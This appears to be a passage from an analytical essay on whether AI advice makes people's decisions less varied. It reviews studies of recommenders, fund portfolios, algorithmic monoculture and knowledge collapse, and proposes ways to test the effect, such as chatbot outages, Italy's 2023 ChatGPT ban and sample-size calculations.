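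For example, suppose 100 readers each buy one book, and ten books sell ten copies each. A recommender then leads the 90 people who haven't bought book A to buy it too. Those 90 readers now own two different books instead of one. But A has now sold 100 copies while the other nine books have still sold ten each, so A's share of sales has risen from 10 to 53 percent and the HHI from 0.10 to 0.30.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on the website of a large North American retailer, with more than a million users and about 82,000 products. It compared people who saw recommendations with people who saw none. Recommendations made total sales less diverse across a wide range of product categories, and the effect was larger when the algorithm used data on purchases instead of page views. Individual shoppers' purchases did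 not always become less varied, and could even become more varied. Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but they increased sales of popular products more, so niche products' market share fell.

This experiment isolates the algorithm's effect better than the other records do. The two groups used the same shop at the same time, so fashion and season can't explain the difference between them. The result confirms that people can try more new things and still become more like everyone else. Not every recommender has this effect, since several in the music store experiment described earlier made purchases more diverse. But the generic agent that chose films, books and podcasts for Matz and colleagues' participants similarly produced varied lists that leaned heavily towards popular items.

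These recommenders learn from their own shop's sales and can quickly reinforce a new bestseller. A chatbot's suggestions depend on what people have written, which may favour different products, and they reflect new sales only when its company retrains it or it searches the web. A shopper can also tell a chatbot what they need, which a row of suggested products doesn't allow. But each shop's recommender affects only that shop's customers, while the same few chatbots advise people wherever they shop. If those chatbots recommend the same products, the effect could reach across an entire market.

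### What scientists study

AI may be narrowing the range of topics that scientists choose to study. *AI Expands Scientists’ Impact but Contracts Science’s Focus* (2024), by Hao and colleagues, argues that AI speeds up work in established fields with plenty of data and does less to open up new ones. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives figures from a later version of the study. Scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't, but AI adoption reduces the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63 percent and their engagement with one another by 22 percent. Popular topics attract "lonely crowds" of papers that build on the same earlier work but have little to do with each other.

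AI may not have caused all of this. Scientists choose whether to use it, and it is most useful to those who already have a lot of data, so many AI users would have worked in data-rich fields anyway. A simple comparison with other scientists would wrongly count that as an effect of AI. A narrower range of topics among AI users also wouldn't necessarily make science as a whole less varied. As in the savings model, users can become more alike while moving away from everyone else, which can increase the total variety.

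The study also has little to do with advice. Hao and colleagues discuss tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold makes some questions about proteins much quicker to answer, and scientists have good reason to choose questions they can answer. This could make their choices more alike even if none of them asked a chatbot what to work on.

If the explanation is right, chatbots could reduce variety regardless of what they recommend, because people might choose the courses, hobbies or kinds of work that chatbots are good at helping with. Two students who never asked for advice could both pick programming over woodwork. Studies that measure only how similar chatbots' advice is would miss this effect.

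### What fund managers hold

Large investment managers in the United States report their shareholdings to the regulator every quarter. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, used these reports, which contain 99.5 million individual holdings, to test whether AI is leading managers to buy the same shares. For their main comparison, they took managers with at least $500 million and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of portfolios. If one manager has a fraction aᵢ of the portfolio in share i and another has bᵢ, the score is

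Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The measure of overlap between two managers' holdings is 0 when they have no shares in common and 1 when they hold the same shares in the same proportions. It averaged 0.089 from mid-2013 to September 2016 and 0.100 from October 2016 to the end of 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings also rose, from 37.7 percent to 51.9 percent.

These figures can't be evidence about chatbots, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the second period ended. Meng and Chen chose the dividing date to match the first wave of deep learning in asset management, which involved quite different systems. The date also doesn't show which managers were using those systems.

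Portfolios can also become more similar without anyone making a decision. Suppose two managers each have half their money in Apple and the other half in a different small company. Their similarity is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. If Apple's share price doubles and the other prices don't change, Apple makes up two-thirds of each portfolio, and the similarity rises to (4/9) / (5/9), or 0.8, even though neither manager has traded. The largest American technology companies grew enormously over these years, and more money went into funds that track the market. Meng and Chen report separate checks that exclude the largest companies and allow for this passive investing, but the rise from 0.089 to 0.100 is a simple comparison of averages without those adjustments. Market events can also affect the measure, since the average jumped to 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

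Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI with an instrumental variable, one that affects the similarity of portfolios only by changing how much AI a manager uses. Their variable is the fraction of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities, multiplied by the average similarity of all the other managers' portfolios in a given quarter. They treat the first number as a sign of openness to technology.

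Neither number measures AI. A manager who already held popular shares would probably become more like other managers whenever those shares did well, even if nobody used AI. A second version replaces the other managers' similarity with the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue from data centres, which has more to do with AI, but it still relies on who held popular shares to begin with. Meng and Chen ran several tests for other explanations. For example, the method stopped working when they replaced AI with other technology trends such as blockchain. They describe their evidence as suggestive and say the tests can't rule out every other explanation.

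They also found that portfolios tended to be more similar in years when more company filings mentioned artificial intelligence, with a correlation of 0.55. But two things that both increase over a decade will often be correlated even if unrelated. And with only 12 years of filings, counting each year as one data point, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

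Some research on financial markets does involve chatbots or similar systems. Meng and Chen cite two studies from 2025. One, by Bradshaw and others, found that financial analysis written by AI reduced the diversity of information. The other, by Bertomeu and others, used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. The ban cut off people in Italy while those elsewhere kept their access, much as military service separated the South Korean Go players from AI.

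## When is a loss of variety harmful?

Losing variety can be beneficial, depending on why people's choices differed. Professional Go players' corner patterns became more alike while their moves improved, and some of the openings that chess players gave up may have been bad.

Some differences fit people's needs, as when most patients take penicillin but someone with an allergy takes another drug. Some benefit the whole group, because people who try different things discover more and are less likely to fail together. Others are mistakes, as when two doctors treat the same illness differently and one of them is wrong.

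Measures of variety don't show whether a loss of variety is harmful. Suppose 100 people have sore throats, and antibiotics would help 30 of them. Their doctors decide correctly 80 percent of the time, so 24 of the 30 get antibiotics, but so do 14 of the other 70. The doctors make 20 wrong decisions, and the HHI of their choices is 0.53. If they all follow an AI system that is always right, their choices become less varied and the HHI rises to 0.58, but they make no mistakes. If they all follow one that always advises against antibiotics, their choices also become less varied and the HHI rises to 1, but 30 people miss a treatment that would have helped them.

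### Differences that are mistakes

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters' figures to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case.

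Health researchers call variation in treatment unwarranted when illness, medical evidence and patients' wishes don't explain it. In 1973, Wennberg and Gittelsohn reported that surgeons removed tonsils from 13 people per 10,000 each year in one part of Vermont and 151 in another. Children's need for the operation is unlikely to differ that much between neighbouring towns. If shared advice brought these rates together at a sensible level, many children would avoid an unnecessary operation.

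Shared advice removes noise but gives everyone the adviser's own bias. The average squared error of a set of judgements is

bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose 100 people estimate the same cost, with no bias and noise of $10, so the average squared error is 100. An assistant then gives them all an answer that is $5 too low. The average squared error falls to 25, so people are typically closer to the truth.

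But the group's average estimate gets worse. When 100 people make independent errors, most errors cancel out, and the average is typically about $1 off. With the assistant, it is $5 off, because many people make the same mistake when they share a source. These correlated errors matter most when an outcome, such as a market price, depends on everyone's combined judgement.

### Failing together

When many firms rely on the same system, correlated errors can make disasters more likely even if individual failures become rarer. Suppose 100 firms each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average ten fail each year, and the chance that more than 20 fail is less than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose they all switch to a better system that has only a 5 percent chance of failing each year, but every firm fails when it does. The expected number of firm failures halves to five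 a year, but the chance that all 100 fail in the same year rises to 1 in 20.

Which arrangement is worse depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure does the same damage however many others there are, the shared system is better. But if the surviving firms can cover for ten failed firms and not for 100, the damage grows faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square of that number, the average damage is 109 for the independent firms and 500 for those sharing a system.

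The danger is smaller when fewer firms use the shared system. If only 30 firms use it, those 30 fail when it does, and about seven of the others fail in a typical year anyway. The danger also depends on whether losses spread. A bad restaurant recommendation spoils many separate dinners, while bad investment advice to a whole country could cause losses that spread to people who never asked for it.

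### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Correlated errors can also do harm without a dramatic failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

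Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. A firm using its own judgement ranks the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. They miss the excellent candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 15 percent of the time.

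If both firms use their own judgement, the one that hires first misses the excellent candidate 40 percent of the time. When that happens, the other firm chooses between the excellent candidate and the remaining mediocre one, and it chooses correctly 70 percent of the time. It ranks the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time. It ranks that candidate second another 20 percent of the time, and in half of those cases the first firm has already hired its favourite. Both firms therefore miss the excellent candidate only 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent, of the time.

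The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Its own judgement | 40.5% | 44.0% |

The algorithm gives the firm a better chance in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each ends up with a 42.5 percent chance. If neither had adopted it, each would have had a 44 percent chance. They do worse because firms that share a ranking are less likely to correct each other's mistakes. When the ranking leads one firm to overlook the excellent candidate, the other hires that person only 50 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a firm using its own judgement.

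The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate last less than 12 percent of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. The theorem shows that a better shared adviser can do harm, but not that it usually will.

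### How large can the loss be?

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss is limited when each firm picks the source of advice that suits it best. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper.) The best possible assignment of sources to firms never yields more than twice the total value of the firms' own choices, however many firms and sources there are. In the example above, the best assignment is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own judgement. The excellent candidate then gets a job 91 percent of the time, only 1.07 times the 85 percent when both use the algorithm.

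The proof divides the people hired under the best assignment into those an earlier firm would already have hired when the firms chose for themselves and those who were still available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the total value, the firms already get at least half. Otherwise, the second group accounts for most of the value, and the firms could have hired people at least as good, on average, by switching to the sources they use under the best assignment. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

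The limit assumes that all firms agree on what each candidate is worth, that no candidate is worth less than nothing, and that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Without the last assumption, the loss has no limit. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow a bad hire to cost more than they produce, and in some of their examples sharing an algorithm turns an overall gain into a loss.

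The limit on losses also depends on firms choosing their sources well, and people often misjudge how good their own decisions are, as many participants in the pension experiment did. The limit is relative to the best possible assignment using only the sources that firms still have. If every firm dismisses its recruiters because the algorithm is better, that best assignment gets worse too, and the limit doesn't include this loss. Even where the limit applies, half the value of the best possible assignment could be lost.

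*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture doesn't have to lose information. In its simulation of firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best when they shared the average of all the independent estimates. A single system that combines many people's opinions can therefore make better decisions than those people would make separately.

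Hedden and Raghavan concede that building one may be impractical, because someone would have to keep collecting every hiring manager's opinion. They also point out that critics of monoculture tend to exaggerate how much independence it destroys. Human recruiters share biases too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents.

### Rejected everywhere

Even if the average decision improves, the same people could lose every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenisation". They measure it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems' failures were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, all three will reject only one reliable borrower in 1,000, but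 if they use the same model, all three will reject one in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) says that Bommasani and colleagues' results support the idea that systems built from shared components are more likely to exclude the same people.

Separate models can also share a blind spot. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining a model on the same data can help when its mistake came from chance in training. It doesn't help when the data contain no one like the applicant. If one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no one from that group, while a sample of 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. Three chatbots trained on much the same text may therefore be less useful than three independent opinions.

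Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't increase the number of people who miss out when the number of places is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though monoculture may change which ten. A particular group isn't necessarily safer with 90 algorithms, even though they are unlikely all to be biased against it, because people can miss out without any algorithm ranking them last. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Whether monoculture makes it more likely that a whole group will miss out depends on the algorithms' biases.

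Sharing a ranking can even help the people who succeed. Suppose two universities have 25 places each, and 100 students apply to both, with half preferring each one. If the universities rank students identically, the top 50 get in, and nearly all of them get their first choice. If the rankings are independent, each university has to make about 29 offers to fill its places, because some students get two. About 29 students then get their first choice and 21 their second. In both cases, 50 students get no place.

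This is a simple version of a result that Hedden and Raghavan attribute to Peng and Garg (2024), who studied markets with many firms and more candidates than jobs. With a shared algorithm, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Separate algorithms let people improve their results by applying to more places, which favours those with the time and money to do it. But separate algorithms can also pick better people. If extreme errors are rare, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100 percent as the number of firms grows, but if they are common, the firms choose almost at random.

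The risk may also be greater for some groups than for others. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) models colleges that agree more closely about some groups of students than about others. When colleges agree more about one group, more students in every group get their first choice, but more students in that group get no place at all. This happens even if each college treats the groups equally, because a second application helps a student less when it repeats the result of the first.

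All this assumes a fixed number of places, which many of the decisions people bring to chatbots don't involve. If three chatbots all miss the same rare disease, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work because this makes its structure too different from that of hiring.

### Too little trying

When people make different choices, they also learn things that are useful to others. Suppose a good new restaurant has a few bad nights when it opens. If everyone relies on an assistant that recommends the place with the best record, nobody goes back, and nobody finds out that the bad nights were a fluke. If the town's diners instead belong to three groups that don't share information, and each group has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly giving up on the restaurant, the chance that all three give up on it is less than 1 percent.

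Hedden and Raghavan consider this the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking the one that had done better so far. Separate groups were more likely than a single group to produce enough information to identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that this holds whenever the sequence of choices is long enough.

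However, they add that most big online platforms deliberately show users some less-proven options to learn about those options. People also try such options because their tastes differ, they like taking risks, or they ignore recommendations. By this reasoning, discovery is protected when people often don't follow recommendations, and delegation weakens that protection because fewer people depart from the agent's choice.

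### When people stop finding things out for themselves

Relying on advice could also shrink what people know collectively. The term "knowledge collapse" has two meanings. In the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), it means the risk from chatbots offering a narrower range of information than web search, as Wright and colleagues found they do. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use it for the more drastic possibility that shared knowledge dwindles to nothing.

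In one model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much one can afford to lose. People learn both at once. What they learn about themselves benefits them directly, while what they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others, as when a programmer posts the solution to a rare bug. If an AI agent gives people good personal advice, they lose their main reason to learn, so they also stop adding to general knowledge.

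General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures it by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. Each period,

1 / next period's knowledge = 1 / (current knowledge + new learning) + change in the world.

Suppose knowledge stands at 5, people add 5 each period, and the change term is 0.1. Then 1/10 + 0.1 is 0.2, and 1/0.2 is 5, so knowledge stays at 5. If AI leads people to add only 2, knowledge falls to 4.1, then 3.8, and settles at about 3.6 rather than collapsing.

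In the model, knowledge collapses only if people put less and less effort into learning as knowledge falls. This can happen because learning about one's own situation is less useful to someone who understands less in general. But a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort must reduce effort by more than 4 percent. If it does, knowledge has a tipping point, below which it collapses. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and above a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that summaries of the model often leave out the condition on effort.

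Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how strongly people respond in practice. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) cites falling activity on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The decline is consistent with the model, in which people contribute less, but it doesn't show that they respond strongly enough to cause a collapse.

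People in the model are also unusually alike. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap, and argues that overlap would change its main results about stability. In real life, older people who learned without AI can teach younger ones.

The AI in the model gives each person advice that suits them, so people's choices could stay as varied as ever even if the knowledge behind those choices disappeared. Studies that measure only variety would not detect this harm.

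Several things could prevent a collapse. Compulsory training, such as a doctor's, keeps people learning even when the immediate reward falls. Good ways of pooling knowledge, such as open repositories and public forums, make each person's effort more productive, and in the model they always leave people better off. AI can also produce general knowledge, especially where a computer can check the answers, as in games and mathematical proofs. In the model, even a small steady supply of such knowledge rules out a complete collapse, though more accurate personal advice still reduces how much people contribute.

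Acemoglu and colleagues also consider limiting the accuracy of personal advice. Their optimal policy withholds this advice until knowledge has recovered, then permanently caps its accuracy. This would make people's decisions worse today to avoid crossing a threshold that nobody has measured, so it would be hard to justify without evidence that effort responds that strongly.

Keeping several specialised AI systems may be an easier precaution. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that pool what people believe. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse at learning about at least one topic.

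## What evidence would test the prediction?

The claim that AI will make decisions less diverse is too vague to test. If pension choices don't become more alike, its supporters can point to choices of phone instead, or to a different measure or a later date. A testable version would specify the decision, the people, the measure, the period and the size of the change. For example, one could predict that access to a chatbot will reduce the variance in the percentage of their pension that employees hold in company shares by at least 18 percent within 12 months. The test would cover employees who join a workplace pension next year and choose their own investments, and would compare those who have access to a chatbot with similar employees who don't.

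The prediction fails if the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in diversity excludes a fall of 18 percent or more. That figure comes from the earlier savings model, in which 30 percent of people ask a chatbot and the advice matches the average unaided choice. Without a stated size, even a tiny fall would count as success. A finding of no significant change doesn't by itself refute the prediction, because a small study may miss a real effect.

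### Rival predictions

People who doubt that outcomes will converge have different reasons, and each reason leads to a different prediction.

| View | People's choices | Outcomes | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause convergence | Variety falls by the stated amount | Variety falls too | Heavy use with little change in variety |
| Personalisation offsets it | Variety stays about the same, and choices fit people's circumstances | Little change | People with different needs move to the same option |
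| Markets offset it | Variety falls | Little change once prices and supply adjust | Market shares stay concentrated |
| Only errors disappear | People leave bad options, but still differ over good ones | People are better off | People leave good options for the modal one |

The pension example is a weak test of the claim about markets because an investment fund doesn't fill up like a restaurant. New products could also offset convergence. Lam (2025) found that when firms using generative AI entered markets for creative goods such as images, the variety of goods produced and sold increased, even though AI products crowded out others.

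To test whether chatbots reduce diversity only by eliminating errors, researchers have to judge the quality of the options before they see the results. Suppose a pension plan offers two American share funds and two European ones. The funds in each pair hold the same shares, but one charges twice as much. At first, 100 employees divide evenly among the four funds, so the HHI, a measure of concentration, is 0.25. If a chatbot moves everyone to the cheaper fund in their current pair, the HHI doubles to 0.5, but employees' holdings differ as much as before. If it moves everyone to the cheaper American fund, those differences disappear too.

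People might also adjust their choices when they know that others use the same assistant. *AI in Information Cascades* describes analysts who recommend a stock one after another. A shared AI signal makes identical recommendations more likely, but analysts who understand this give less weight to a run of them. An experiment could test this by telling only some participants that earlier choosers had used the same chatbot.

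### Giving some people access

The most direct test is to give a random half of the participants an assistant, then compare how much people differ within each group. Random assignment means the two groups would otherwise be about equally varied. A third group with a personalised assistant would show whether personalisation preserves variety.

People who don't already use a chatbot are getting harder to find, so researchers may have to take access away from users instead. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which knowledge workers went without language models for four days. Such a study could underestimate convergence if people keep habits or preferences they picked up from the chatbot.

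AI companies could run much larger trials. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a language-model platform, with 9,092 observations in one analysis. It used entropy as an outcome to measure how varied each user's own purposes were. To test whether users' choices are becoming more alike, a company would have to compare choices between users.

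Trials of this kind miss effects on prices and on other people. In the town with ten restaurants, suppose only five of the 100 diners get the chatbot. One would have gone to restaurant A anyway, and two of the other four follow the chatbot's advice to go there. A then has 22 customers for 20 seats, so two people miss out. If everyone asked the chatbot, 40 would. The two who miss out in the trial could be people without the chatbot, so the trial can affect its own control group.

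### Randomising whole towns or markets

Researchers can randomly choose whole towns, school districts or online marketplaces, so that the comparison includes the effects of full restaurants, higher prices and people copying their neighbours. They can't easily take chatbots away from a town, but they could offer free subscriptions in some towns or change how a local booking assistant makes recommendations.

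Trials that give chatbot access to different shares of people in different towns, say 10, 30 and 60 percent, would test the savings model's prediction that variety can rise before it falls. But these trials are expensive and may end before new restaurants open or existing ones change their menus. People may also travel to towns with a different level of access.

When there are too few towns to compare, researchers can switch the assistant on and off in the same place, for example in alternate weeks. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive AI systems, cites research on these "switchback" experiments. Switching works best for quick decisions, such as where to eat, and badly for decisions with lasting effects, because advice from one week can influence choices in the next.

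### Launches and updates

Companies often launch a product in one country before another, so researchers can compare the two without running an experiment. The comparison covers whole markets, but companies choose where to launch first, and those countries may already have been changing faster. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Code* that the effect has more time to build up in early adopters, which can distort estimates of the average effect across all adopters. If variety is still falling in the first country when the second gets the product, using the first as the control group could hide the effect in the second.

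Updates can change which option a chatbot recommends most often while the products on sale stay the same, as with the Fitbit watch that lost 25 percentage points in Allouah and colleagues' shopping experiment. If 10 percent of shoppers ask such a chatbot and pass-through is 0.37, the watch's share of sales should fall by

0.10 × 0.37 × 25 = 0.9 percentage points.

Researchers could test this by asking the chatbot the same questions every day and matching the answers to sales. Products whose recommendations didn't change could serve as a control group. But an update may also attract new users or improve other features, so its release date alone is weak evidence, as in the chess study. The design measures how much changes in recommendations affect purchases, but it can't show how varied purchases would be without the chatbot, because the old and new versions may each direct everyone to a single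 product.

### When ChatGPT stops working

Chatbot outages remove access suddenly, usually for reasons unrelated to people's decisions. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used them to study the American stock market. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level during eight ChatGPT outages in 2023. The fall began only after about 30 minutes, which suggests people were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders.

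Whether people's trades follow the AI's view is better evidence of convergence than how much they trade, because trading can fall without becoming more varied. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that individual investors' trades began to match AI-generated sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the match weakened during outages.

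*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests convergence more directly by comparing trading in 2,340 American stocks during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Three measures of disagreement between investors rose during the outages, as the convergence prediction implies. But these measures are based on unusual trading volume, which can have causes other than disagreement.

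The study also measured how far individual investors' orders leaned towards buying or selling. If ChatGPT makes people trade alike, orders should lean less to one side without it. The estimate was that they leaned more, but they didn't change significantly. The balance between buying and selling swung more from one five-minute interval to the next without ChatGPT, which He interprets as less coordination. However, people also made 6.3 percent fewer trades, and a balance calculated from fewer trades varies more by chance. If trades were independent, this alone would increase the swings by about 3 percent.

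Stock prices moved together less during chatbot outages. Within industries, the strongest shared movement explained 14.1 percent of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 20.8 percent at other times. This supports the prediction, but prices reflect everyone's trades, including those of professional investors who may use AI differently.

Outages suit decisions that people make within minutes. The 21 in this study lasted 101 minutes on average, and someone choosing a pension would simply wait. People can also switch to another assistant. LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which could help to show how much switching matters. Researchers will have more chances to use this design, since ChatGPT had already had its third disruption of the year by May, according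 to The Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?*

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A ban lasts longer than an outage, and neighbouring countries can serve as a comparison. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing their personal data. The service was unavailable from 31 March to 28 April 2023 (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024, *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*).

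The standard way to analyse such a ban is called difference-in-differences. The estimated effect is

(Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (France during the ban − France before).

Suppose the HHI of phone purchases fell from 0.20 to 0.17 in Italy and from 0.20 to 0.19 in France. The estimate would be −0.02, which would suggest that ChatGPT had been making purchases more concentrated. This assumes that the HHI would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries.

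Several studies have measured the ban's effect on how much work programmers do, with different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half for two business days, then recovered.

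Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people. They found that losing access to ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on output, but less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something during the first two business days. Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 people for 16 weeks and found that losing access reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. They also found that novices gained most from having access, the opposite of the 2024 result for less experienced programmers.

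The studies used different measures, comparison countries and periods. The 2024 paper covered only four working days on either side of the ban's start, just before Easter, although it reported no similar effect before Easter the previous year. A study of variety could have the same problem if researchers chose the measure and period after seeing the data.

Many Italians also kept some access. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index on the first working day of the ban. Bolici and colleagues list VPNs and "pizzagpt", an Italian alternative, among the fastest-rising related searches. Claude, Google's Bard and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot also remained available.

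In the savings model, suppose 30 percent of people use the assistant and half of them get around a ban. The variance then rises from 82 to 91, instead of the 100 it would reach if everyone lost access. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that VPNs and other assistants made little difference to their results. But many employers block VPNs, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so the ban may have reduced use more at work than at home, where people make most of their personal decisions.

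A study of financial analysts offers a better model for future work. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company. They used software that detects AI-written text to check that the Italians had used less AI, and found that they issued fewer earnings forecasts. A similar study could test for convergence by measuring how much the forecasts differ rather than counting them.

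He also cites a 2025 study of investors by Even-Tov and others, in which the ban increased "correlation across holdings" and made portfolios more volatile. Since volatility rose, this probably means that the shares each investor owned moved together more. If so, ChatGPT had been helping individuals to diversify, but we can infer little from this about whether different investors owned the same shares.

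### Two candidates from 2026

Lawfare's October 2026 article on AI model licensing describes an interruption that researchers could study. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The interruption is a poor test of how people decide without a chatbot, because users could switch to an older Claude model or another company's chatbot. Users of other chatbots are an imperfect control group because they chose a different product.

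The withdrawal could be more useful if treated as a change in the advice users received. If the withdrawn models and their replacements recommended different products, researchers with purchase records could check whether users' choices changed in June and changed back in July. The test wouldn't work for drills, for example, if both sets of models recommended the same five brands.

Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Researchers could check whether New York's eighth-graders ranked a wider variety of high school programmes first after the ban. In Los Angeles, they could compare how varied students' college applications are with how varied they are in nearby districts.

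Both bans are weak tests. Families can still use chatbots at home, where students probably make many of these choices. New York's ban covers the whole city, so no similar public schools there can serve as a control group. With only two districts, any other local change in the same year could explain the result. If the number of applications from each school follows its usual pattern, researchers may learn more from the bans about homework than about where students apply.

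### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the predicted fall in variance if it is real, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. When choices follow a bell curve, each group needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

people, where R is the new variance divided by the old one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. In the savings model with 30 percent of people asking, R is about 0.819, so each group needs roughly 790 people. If access made no difference, the confidence interval from a study this size would typically run from a 13 percent fall to a 15 percent rise, which would be enough to reject the prediction.

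The number needed depends heavily on the adoption share. The table uses the same model, with a pass-through of 0.37 and advice that matches the average.

| Share of people with access who ask | Fall in variance | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 33,500 |
| 10% | 6% | 8,100 |
| 30% | 18% | 790 |
| 60% | 36% | 160 |
| 100% | 60% | 40 |

A study during Italy's ban, only months after ChatGPT's launch, could therefore have found nothing even if those who used it were converging.

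Skewed data require more people, because a few extreme choices can dominate the variance. The 4 in the formula becomes 2(k − 1), where k is the kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and 9 for an exponential curve, in which most people save little and a few save a lot. With an exponential curve, the study would need about 3,150 people per group. Researchers can limit extreme values, as He did with most of the trading data, but they then measure variety mainly among more typical cases.

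Randomising towns also increases the number, because people in the same town resemble one another. With m people from each town, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two neighbours' squared distances from the average choice. With 100 people per town and ρ of only 0.05, each group needs about 4,700 people in 47 towns. Adding more people from the same few towns helps very little. In the same way, He had 1.56 million observations but only 21 outages.

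### Records and traps

Existing records could supply samples of this size for several kinds of decision.

| Record | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pension allocations | Each person's exact split, often over many years | Many people keep the default |
| College applications | Students' choices as well as the places they get | Admission rules and fees change |
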